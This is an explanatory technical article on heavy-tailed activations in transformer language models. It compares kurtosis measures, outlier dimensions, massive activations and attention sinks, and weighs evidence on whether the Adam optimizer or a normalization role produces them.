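# Do heavy-tailed activation directions in transformers mark meaningful structure or optimizer artifacts?

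## Heavy tails in a transformer and two ways to measure them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer updates these numbers in turn. Most activations are small, but a very few are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2.

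A bell curve, or Gaussian, almost never produces a value that far out. A distribution with many more extreme values than a Gaussian is called heavy-tailed. Heavy tails make it harder to store activations at low precision, because one huge value means that all the values sharing its scale must be rounded more coarsely. They also raise a question for interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, because an extreme value could correspond to something in the text or could be a by-product of training.

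The question is difficult partly because "heavy-tailed" has two meanings here. It can describe the numbers in one token's list of activations, or how a single quantity varies from token to token. Activations can be heavy-tailed in one sense without being heavy-tailed in the other.

### The residual stream

The list of numbers that a token carries is its residual stream, a vector $x$ with $d$ entries that every layer reads from and adds to. The framing goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In most current models a block $F$ acts on the stream like this:

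$$x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

The stream is a running sum, so a large value that one block adds stays until a later block subtracts it. A coordinate is one entry of $x$ in the standard basis, the basis that the stored weight matrices use.

The normalization step keeps the size of a block's input under control. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older version, LayerNorm. Applied to the stream, it subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

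$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{j} x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the mean subtraction did little useful work and dropped it. Their RMSNorm performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. The Llama models use it:

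$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}x_j^2}.$$

In both formulas, $g_i$ is the gain, a learned scale for coordinate $i$. In LayerNorm, $b_i$ is a learned offset. The denominator is computed from all the coordinates, so a single huge entry makes every other entry smaller after normalization.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether a statement is true or a noun is plural. Most interpretability work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, given by a unit vector $u$, and that the dot product $u\cdot x$ measures how much of the feature is present at a token. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to word embeddings, where researchers found that the vector for "king", minus "man",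 plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The direction $u$ need not line up with a coordinate. A feature can spread over all $d$ coordinates, and a model may represent more than $d$ features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

### Why the coordinates should not matter

Mathematically, we have good reason to expect features to spread out. If we rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights, the model still computes exactly the same function.

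Take a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which rotates vectors (and possibly reflects them) without changing their length. Leave the gain out for now. Since $Qx$ is as long as $x$, RMSNorm divides both by the same number, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Write a block as $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the nonlinear part. Now change the weights. Multiply each token's starting vector by $Q$, replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$ in every block, and replace the final matrix $W_{\text{head}}$, which turns the stream into predictions, by $W_{\text{head}}Q^\top$. The new stream starts at $Qx$, and a block computes

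$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

So $\phi$ receives the same numbers as before. The block then adds $Q$ times its old output to $Qx$, which gives $Q$ times the old sum. The stream stays a rotated copy of the original through every layer until $W_{\text{head}}Q^\top$ undoes the rotation. Any bias that a block adds to the stream must also be multiplied by $Q$. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the same $Q$ must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, because they share one stream.

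Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and built a compression method on it. By choosing the rotations well and then deleting the least important directions, they removed up to 25% of LLaMA-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

The argument above works as it stands for a normalization layer with one gain shared by all coordinates. Multiplying each coordinate by a separate gain $g_i$ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which commutes with every rotation only if all its entries are equal. With per-coordinate gains, one must therefore first merge the gains into the next weight matrix, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$. This is always possible because a linear map directly follows the normalization, and *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running rotated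 models at 4-bit precision, includes this step. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues merge that operation into the neighbouring matrices too.

So a trained model with per-coordinate gains can still have equivalent rotated versions. But the gains may matter during training, when the optimizer adjusts each $g_i$ separately.

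The symmetry also holds in finite-precision arithmetic, where rounding errors could break it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with a single shared gain and then multiplied random rotations into its weights. The loss, about 3.02 nats before rotation, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

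A model has a privileged basis if its axes behave differently from randomly chosen directions. The function a transformer computes gives no reason to expect one. A feature of strength $a$ along a random direction adds only about $a/\sqrt d$ to each coordinate. When extreme values recur in the same few coordinates, something must have singled out those coordinates, and the forward computation alone does not explain what.

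Ordinary activations also show some evidence of a milder asymmetry. De Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in the other, and then repeated the matching after a random rotation. With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the drop appeared in all 12 pairs.

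### Kurtosis across coordinates and across tokens

The usual number for heaviness of tails is kurtosis. For a quantity $X$ with mean $m$, it is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\mathbb E[(X-m)^4]}{\left(\mathbb E[(X-m)^2]\right)^2}.$$

A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, whatever its width. Some papers report kurtosis, and others report excess kurtosis, which subtracts that 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare events because it raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a deviation ten times larger than another adds ten thousand times as much to the numerator.

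Let $x_{t,i}$ be coordinate $i$ of the stream at token $t$. Across-coordinate kurtosis treats the $d$ entries of one token's vector as the sample:

$$K_{\text{coord}}(t)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_{t,i}-\bar x_t)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_{t,i}-\bar x_t)^2\right)^2},\qquad \bar x_t=\frac1d\sum_i x_{t,i}.$$

Elhage and colleagues compute this for many tokens and use the mean to test for a privileged basis. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent Gaussian draws, up to an overall scale. If every feature lies along a random direction, each entry of the stream is a sum of such draws, so the entries are also Gaussian and their expected kurtosis is 3. A higher value is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features themselves might happen to take Gaussian values.

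Across-token kurtosis fixes a direction $u$ and follows the projection $y_t=u\cdot x_t$ over $T$ tokens:

$$K_{\text{token}}(u)=\frac{\frac1T\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^4}{\left(\frac1T\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2\right)^2},\qquad \bar y=\frac1T\sum_t y_t.$$

The kurtosis of the projections $u\cdot x_t$ does not depend on the choice of basis, because applying a rotation $Q$ to both the data and the direction leaves each projection unchanged, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qx_t)=u\cdot x_t$. Across-coordinate kurtosis can change under rotation. If a stream has large outliers in a few coordinates, a random rotation spreads them over all the others, and Elhage and colleagues found that the kurtosis was then almost exactly equal to 3.

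A third convention looks deceptively similar. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute a root-mean-square size for each coordinate over all $T$ tokens, and then take a fourth-moment ratio over those sizes without subtracting the mean:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t x_{t,j}^2},\qquad K_{\text{RMS}}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

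This measure ranges from 1, when all coordinates have the same typical size, to $d$, when one coordinate is far larger than the rest. Its baseline is 1 rather than 3, so a value of 3 already means the coordinates differ a good deal in size.

### Three artificial streams

Synthetic data can show how far these measures can disagree. Let every coordinate of every token be independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, with $d=1000$. We then add one disturbance at a time.

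The first case is a constant offset, with 30 added to one coordinate on every token. Within a token, the mean of the entries is 0.03 and the variance is about $(1000+900)/1000=1.9$. The fourth central moment is about 815, nearly all of it from the one large entry, so the across-coordinate kurtosis is $815/1.9^2\approx 226$. Across tokens, that coordinate is a Gaussian centred on 30. Kurtosis subtracts the mean, so the across-token value is 3, the same as for any Gaussian.

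Next, drop the offset and add a sparse feature, of size 10, on 1% of tokens, along a random direction $u$. The projection onto $u$ is unit noise plus 10 times an on-off variable with $p=0.01$. The on-off variable contributes $100\times0.01\times0.99=0.99$ to the variance, for a total of 1.99. The excess kurtosis follows from the fourth cumulant, which is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for Gaussian noise and adds up over independent terms, so only the on-off part counts:

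$$\frac{10^4\,p(1-p)\,[1-6p(1-p)]}{1.99^2}=\frac{10^4\times0.0099\times0.9406}{3.96}\approx 23.5.$$

The across-token kurtosis along $u$ is thus about 26.5. Within a token, the across-coordinate kurtosis stays near 3 even when the feature is active, because the feature adds only about $10/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$ to a typical coordinate, in a pattern that itself looks Gaussian. The across-token kurtosis along any single coordinate also stays near 3, so finding the feature requires looking along the right direction.

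The final example is a rare spike, which adds 1000 to one coordinate on one token in 1000. On the affected token, the entries have a variance of about 1000 and a fourth central moment of about $9.96\times10^8$, so the across-coordinate kurtosis is 996, close to the maximum of about 998 for 1000 numbers. The across-token kurtosis along the affected coordinate is also 996, because the spike affects one entry in 1000 in both cases. But the *mean* across-coordinate kurtosis is only $(996+999\times3)/1000\approx4$, because the other 999 tokens have no spike.

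The table gives plain kurtosis, with no 3 subtracted.

| Disturbance | Counterpart in real models | Across-coordinate kurtosis, mean over tokens | Across-token kurtosis, along the affected direction | He and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in one coordinate, every token | outlier dimension | 226 | 3 | 225 |
| 10 along a random direction, 1% of tokens | sparse feature | 3 | 26.5 | 1 |
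| 1000 in one coordinate, one token in 1000 | massive activation | 4 (996 on the affected token) | 996 | 251 |

The bottom row shows that published kurtosis figures may not be comparable if they were computed differently. The same data have a kurtosis of 4 if one computes it per token and then averages, and 251 if one pools over tokens first, as He and colleagues do. The order makes almost no difference for a constant offset.

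The sparse feature's direction was random. If it lay exactly along a coordinate instead, the across-coordinate kurtosis would reach about 11 on the active tokens, but the mean over all tokens would still be only 3.1. If each of the 1000 coordinates carried its own such feature, a typical token would have ten active features, and both measures would be in the mid-twenties. Across-coordinate kurtosis can therefore detect sparse features, provided there are many of them and they line up with the coordinates.

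### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Real models contain counterparts of the constant offset and the rare spike, and the literature is not consistent about what to call them.

An outlier dimension is a fixed coordinate that is unusually large on most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first one. Sun and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four such values among about 40,000 activations in a layer. All were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They also looked for outlier dimensions using an earlier definition by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, which requires magnitudes above 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers,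 across nearly all test sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with the coordinates that held massive activations.

That clean separation does not hold everywhere. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. On the first token, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000. Coordinate 1423 is also persistently large on most other tokens, so one coordinate shows both phenomena. (Qiu and colleagues call outlier dimensions "residual sinks".)

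The terms "massive activation" and "outlier dimension" also get swapped. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses excess kurtosis to measure the size of outliers and a separate "fixed-dimension ratio" to measure their structure. The ratio takes each coordinate's mean absolute value over tokens and divides the largest by the median. The paper treats a high ratio as the signature of a massive activation, but the ratio is better at detecting outlier dimensions. In the artificial streams, it is about 38 for the constant offset and only 2.3 for the rare spike, even though the spike is more than thirty times as large.

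An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention whatever its meaning. It concerns the weights that tokens give each other in an attention block rather than the values in the stream. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) coined the term and attributes sinks to the softmax function, which forces each token's attention weights to sum to one. Even when no other token is relevant, the attention must go somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because nearly every later token can attend to them.

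They used Llama-2-13B with a sliding window of recent text to check that the opening tokens matter for their position rather than their content. Once those tokens dropped out of the window, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens brought it down to 5.40, and replacing them with four line breaks gave 5.60.

Attention sinks and massive activations often occur on the same token, but they are distinct. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model with built-in learnable sinks, Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions but no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens.

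Outlier dimensions in trained models also vary from token to token, unlike the constant offset in the example. Their across-token kurtosis depends on how they vary and need not be exactly 3.

### Three explanations and the measurements behind them

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the heavy tails to Adam, the standard optimizer, because it rescales the update to each stored weight separately, which favours the stored coordinates over other directions. Their main evidence is across-coordinate kurtosis.

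Qiu and colleagues argue that the extreme values serve a function, because a large value raises the denominator in a normalization step and so lets the model scale down the other values. The rare spike in the example would raise its token's RMS from about 1 to about 32, shrinking all the other entries by a factor of about 32. Their evidence is the size of the outliers and how training changes when the outliers are limited or removed.

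In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) treat heavy tails as a statistical sign of features, because a direction that responds only to particular contexts should look less Gaussian than a random one. They search for such directions with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for finding the least Gaussian projections of a dataset. They take this measurement across tokens.

Evidence about one measure does not settle what the other shows. If a different optimizer brought across-coordinate kurtosis down to 3, that would be a real finding about outlier dimensions. But it would not show that heavy-tailed directions had disappeared, because a model full of sparse features along random directions would also score 3. Conversely, ICA starts by subtracting the mean over tokens, which removes any constant offset in a coordinate, so the meaning of the directions it finds does not explain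 why the offset was there.

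## The case that the optimizer creates the outliers

Rotating a transformer's residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, leaves its function and loss unchanged, but training need not have the same symmetry. An optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately can make the coordinates in which the weights are stored differ from other directions.

### Adam's update rule

Gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient $g$ of the loss. In practice each gradient comes from a random batch of data, hence the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

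$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g_t.$$

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot g_t,$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

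The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the square root and division are also entry by entry. Both averages start at zero, and the hatted versions correct for that. The default settings are $\alpha=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. Each weight gets its own effective step size. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by roughly $\alpha$ per step, however small the gradients, while a weight whose gradients keep flipping sign barely moves.

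Suppose we describe the same weights in a rotated basis, as $R\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new basis is $Rg$, so an SGD step gives

$$R\theta-\eta Rg=R(\theta-\eta g),$$

which is the old result, rotated. SGD is therefore rotation-equivariant: if we rotate its input, its result simply rotates too. The same goes for SGD with momentum, which steps along a weighted sum of past gradients. Adam lacks this property. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the failure to the squaring, because rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different answer from squaring first and rotating afterwards. The only exceptions are rotations that just reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

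Suppose Adam is training two weights, and their first gradient is $g_1=(1, 0.01)$. On the first step $\hat m_1=g_1$ and $\hat v_1=g_1\odot g_1$, so Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value ($\varepsilon$ is negligible here) and steps by $-\alpha(1,1)$. The second weight moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a hundred times smaller.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that they lie along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. In this basis the gradient is about $(0.714,-0.700)$, and Adam steps by $-\alpha(1,-1)$. If we translate that step back to the original axes, it becomes

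$$-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt2}\big[(1,1)-(-1,1)\big]=-\alpha(\sqrt2,0).$$

The two steps have the same length but point 45 degrees apart. SGD would have stepped along $(1,0.01)$ in both cases.

Singh measured this effect in pairs of small transformers learning addition modulo 47. The copies in each pair were trained on the same data and computed the same function at the start, but Singh had rotated the query and key matrices in each attention head of one copy so that the rotations cancelled out. After a single Adam step, the copies' outputs differed about ten thousand times more than those of a control pair that started $10^{-7}$ apart. The copies stayed as close as the control pair under SGD, and they also stayed close under "scalar-Adam", a variant in which all weights share one second-moment average. The divergence therefore comes from Adam's separate denominator for each weight, not from adaptive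 step sizes in general. The experiment demonstrates Adam's basis dependence, but it provides no evidence about outliers because the rotations were inside attention heads rather than in the residual stream.

For the residual stream, SGD's equivariance gives a definite prediction. Take a transformer with a single-gain RMSNorm and Gaussian starting weights. A rotated set of starting weights is exactly as likely as the original, and SGD turns it into a rotated copy of the same trained model. Over random starts, each token's vector is therefore equally likely to point in any direction. The expected across-coordinate kurtosis is then

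$$\frac{3(d-1)}{d+1},$$

or 2.995 for $d=1280$, whatever features the model has learned. With Adam the argument fails, because the rotated start no longer leads to a rotated copy.

### Ruling out the other suspects

Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the cause by ruling out other causes. They started from the outliers that Tim Dettmers and colleagues described in *LLM.int8()* (2022), which are coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Dettmers and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters, and used models from three training frameworks to make sure that a software bug wasn't causing the outliers. In large models, they found outliers either in most layers or in none.

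Elhage and colleagues investigated why the outliers lie on coordinates at all. They noted, but did not pursue, the obvious question of what such coordinates represent.

They reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with $d=1280$, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 "outlier dimensions". They counted a coordinate if its magnitude ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a single spike in 131,072 tokens was enough. The count may therefore include coordinates that hold only massive activations, as well as persistent outlier dimensions.

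To avoid an arbitrary threshold they turned to across-coordinate kurtosis, and the measured values were far above the 3 that random feature directions predict.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, since its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each dimension both depend on the basis. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a single-gain RMSNorm, which does not depend on the basis. The model performed just as well, and its activations had tails about as heavy as before, or slightly heavier.

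Floating-point precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help a model to keep large and small features in different coordinates, as Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated. A random rotation should have damaged the finished model if it relied on this separation, but it did not. However, that test covers only the forward pass. Gradients also span many orders of magnitude, so rounding could still have shaped the model during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained new models with rotations built in.

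### Shared and independent rotations

In the "shared rotation" model, every block reads the stream $s$ through one fixed random rotation $R$ and writes back through its transpose:

$$s\leftarrow s+R^\top F(\mathrm{Norm}(Rs)).$$

In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own random rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and in both the kurtosis of $s$ was almost exactly 3.

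Elhage and colleagues then looked at the stream after the rotation, just before it enters the feed-forward block. They call this the computation basis because the stored weights operate in it. With the shared rotation, the tails there were about as heavy as the baseline's.

A little algebra explains why. Let $z=Rs$ and multiply the update by $R$. With a single-gain norm, since $RR^\top=I$,

$$z\leftarrow z+F(\mathrm{Norm}(z)),$$

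which is the ordinary transformer again. The stored weights get the same gradients as in the baseline, so Adam makes the same updates. Apart from rounding, the shared-rotation model simply is the baseline, with its stream written in other coordinates. Heavy tails in $z$ were therefore guaranteed unless rounding in the stream had caused them in the first place. This makes the experiment a good test of the floating-point hypothesis, but it can't tell Adam apart from any other cause that acts on the stored weights.

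The model with independent rotations is more informative, because no change of variables turns it back into the baseline. If a block writes a large value along one of its own axes, the next block reads it through an unrelated rotation, which spreads it over all 1,280 coordinates with roughly $1/\sqrt{1280}\approx0.028$ of the original size in each. The blocks therefore share no coordinate on which their separate effects could add up. In this model the tails nearly vanished from the computation basis too, with small ones remaining mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that each layer alone has a small effect and that the outliers come from all the layers acting together in a shared basis.

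Since this model trained as well as the baseline, large values on particular coordinates do not seem necessary for good performance, at least at this scale. (Adam itself is more sensitive to a rotation of the entire weight space, under which GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly, as Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found.)

None of these experiments changed the optimizer. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation they knew of that treats coordinates separately. They wrote that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam" and allowed for another, unidentified mechanism.

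### Replacing Adam with SGD

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the missing comparison. They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories simple enough for models of around that size to imitate coherently. Outliers appeared even in this model, which took less than 15 minutes to train on one H100 GPU.

With Adam, excess kurtosis climbed during training and ended above 100. When the same model was trained using SGD with momentum, excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was feasible only because the model was so small.

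This is much more direct evidence than ruling out other causes. The two runs used the same architecture and data and reached the same loss. The slower optimizer also took far more steps, so a lack of training time can't plausibly explain why it produced no outliers. However, this was one small model trained on simple text, and a network a thousand times larger might behave differently.

Swapping Adam for SGD changes more than basis dependence. Singh found that Adam makes higher-rank changes to attention weights than SGD, because it gives weak coordinates relatively large steps. Scalar-Adam would be a better control, since it keeps momentum and an adaptive step size but is rotation-equivariant. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced the nearest existing control, OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in a different basis from the weights. This removes most of the excess kurtosis.

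Even if Adam is the cause, it is not obvious why its basis dependence should produce outliers rather than some other asymmetry. Consider a matrix that writes to the stream, and a first training step on a single token. The matrix's gradient is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient at the stream and $h$ is the vector the matrix multiplies. Adam's first step keeps only the signs:

$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\mathrm{sign}(h)^\top.$$

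This changes every coordinate of the stream by the same magnitude. A vector with equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ entries has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, so Adam's first step spreads the change evenly across the coordinates instead of concentrating it in a few. In the two-weight example, Adam likewise steps along the diagonal, away from the axes.

Later steps may well reverse this. A coordinate moves at nearly full speed if its gradients are consistent from batch to batch and barely moves if they are noisy, and several layers could reinforce the same fast-moving coordinate. This explanation is plausible, but neither Elhage and colleagues nor Caples and Neuhaus tested it.

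Caples acknowledged this gap in a comment on the work. He noted that Adam collects statistics for each coordinate, then wrote, "Somehow, this causes model features to align with basis dimensions." SGD treats all directions alike, so in his view a model trained with it lacks a privileged basis only because a random initialization is so unlikely to contain one. He guessed that a model trained with Adam and then switched to SGD would keep its privileged basis, since nothing in SGD works against it.

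### Alignment is not size

Since across-coordinate kurtosis depends on the basis, the SGD-trained model could still contain directions just as extreme as those in the Adam-trained one.

In the artificial stream with 1,000 coordinates of unit noise, a constant offset of 30 in one coordinate gave an across-coordinate kurtosis of 226. If an offset of the same size lies along a random direction instead, each coordinate receives only about $30/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.95$, in a Gaussian-looking pattern, and the kurtosis drops back to about 3.

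A measure that doesn't change under rotation could tell these possibilities apart. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use one:

$$\gamma=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector over tokens and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The squared length of $\sigma$ is the total variance, which a rotation leaves alone. In the artificial stream $\gamma$ is about 0.95 wherever the offset points. If $\gamma$ turned out to be similar in the Adam and SGD models, then Adam would merely be lining up a large direction with a coordinate. If it were much lower under SGD, Adam would be responsible for some of the size as well. The kurtosis figures from Caples and Neuhaus are compatible with either. (Massive activations on rare tokens would need a separate check, because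 they hardly affect the mean.)

*S2D* (2026), a method for making activations easier to store at low precision, draws a bolder conclusion from this line of work, that the dominant directions are semantically meaningful but their extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of optimization. Both claims may be right, but the comparison of Adam with SGD supports neither. Kurtosis across coordinates can fall without the magnitude along any direction shrinking, and it gives no information about which text a direction responds to. Adam could align meaningful and meaningless directions with coordinates equally easily.

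### Do learned features line up with the outliers?

Caples and Neuhaus gave one hint that the outliers might be meaningful. They suggested using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check whether learned features align with the outlier coordinates, and wrote that they "have some early evidence that this is the case," but gave no numbers. An SAE is a small network that reconstructs activations using a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often treat each direction in the dictionary as a candidate feature.

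There seems to be no direct follow-up. The nearest result is older and suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that the features' activations did not correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream.

This counts somewhat against the hint, but not decisively. Templeton and colleagues mention the finding in a single sentence, without figures, and do not single out the outlier coordinates. Correlation also subtracts each coordinate's mean, and an outlier coordinate's mean may be the most unusual thing about it. A dictionary entry's direction could put a lot of weight on such a coordinate even if the entry's activation doesn't track that coordinate from token to token.

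There is a problem in the other direction too, because the SAE itself could produce the alignment. Before training, entry $i$ responds to a token with

$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu),$$

and the first term is the same for every token. Simon and colleagues give the example of one coordinate that is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of $+0.01$ on that coordinate adds 10, so the entry fires on everything. A weight of $-0.01$ subtracts 10, and the entry never fires. The outlier has sorted the entries before they have learned anything about the text.

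How much this matters depends on $\gamma$. For an SAE that sets negative responses to zero, Simon and colleagues derive that the share of entries permanently silent from the start is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function and $C\approx4.26$ for a sample of 100,000 tokens. The formula gives 39% at $\gamma=15$, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, and about one in 100,000 at $\gamma=1$. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the observed share was 0.82.

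So the artifact is probably minor in many language models, though its size in the TinyStories model is hard to judge without knowing $\gamma$. Subtracting the mean activation before training the SAE would remove most of the problem. On AlphaFold3, this subtraction cut the share of initially dead entries, including those that lose out to stronger entries, from 98% to under 5%.

With that correction, one could train SAEs on the Adam and SGD models and compare how much dictionary weight falls on the stored coordinates and on randomly rotated axes. If the Adam model's features still favoured its outlier coordinates, that would support the hint, and the next step would be to read the text that activates them.

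## The case that outliers do a job for normalization and attention

A trained model can depend on extreme activations, whatever produced them during training. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no damage.

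They then replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts. This time perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. So the model needs large values in those places, but they don't have to vary with the text. The massive activations work like a bias, the constant $b$ in a linear layer $Wx+b$.

The reason a network would need such a large constant isn't obvious. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers control the size of all the other values, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling.

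### One large coordinate shrinks the rest

Suppose a vector has 100 coordinates, 99 of magnitude 1 and one of larger magnitude $a$. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{(99+a^2)/100}$. Suppose also that its gain is 0.006 for the large coordinate and 1 for the others.

| Outlier $a$ | RMS of the vector | Other coordinates after RMSNorm | Outlier before its gain | Outlier after its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
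| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 7.09 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 9.49 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.060 |

The tiny gain nearly removes the outlier from the next block's input, and the rest of that input shrinks as $a$ grows. Raising $a$ from 10 to 100 makes the input about seven times smaller. If every gain were 1, the normalized output would always have an RMS of 1, and a larger outlier would only take up a bigger share of it.

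Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the outlier's share of the vector's length, $|x_i|/\|x\|$, and let its gain be at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output})\le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

For $a=30$ the bound is about 0.31, and the example reaches it exactly because all the other gains are equal.

Qiu and colleagues found such gains in a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained. Coordinate 304 was persistently large, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most others stayed near 1. With 2,048 coordinates, a normalized entry can't exceed $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$, so at that gain the next block would receive at most 0.18 from that coordinate.

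This is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. If Adam made the coordinate large for no good reason, the network would also have to learn a small gain to stop it from swamping everything else. We can't tell from the finished weights whether an outlier is useful or a nuisance the network has learned to suppress. Finding out requires intervening in training.

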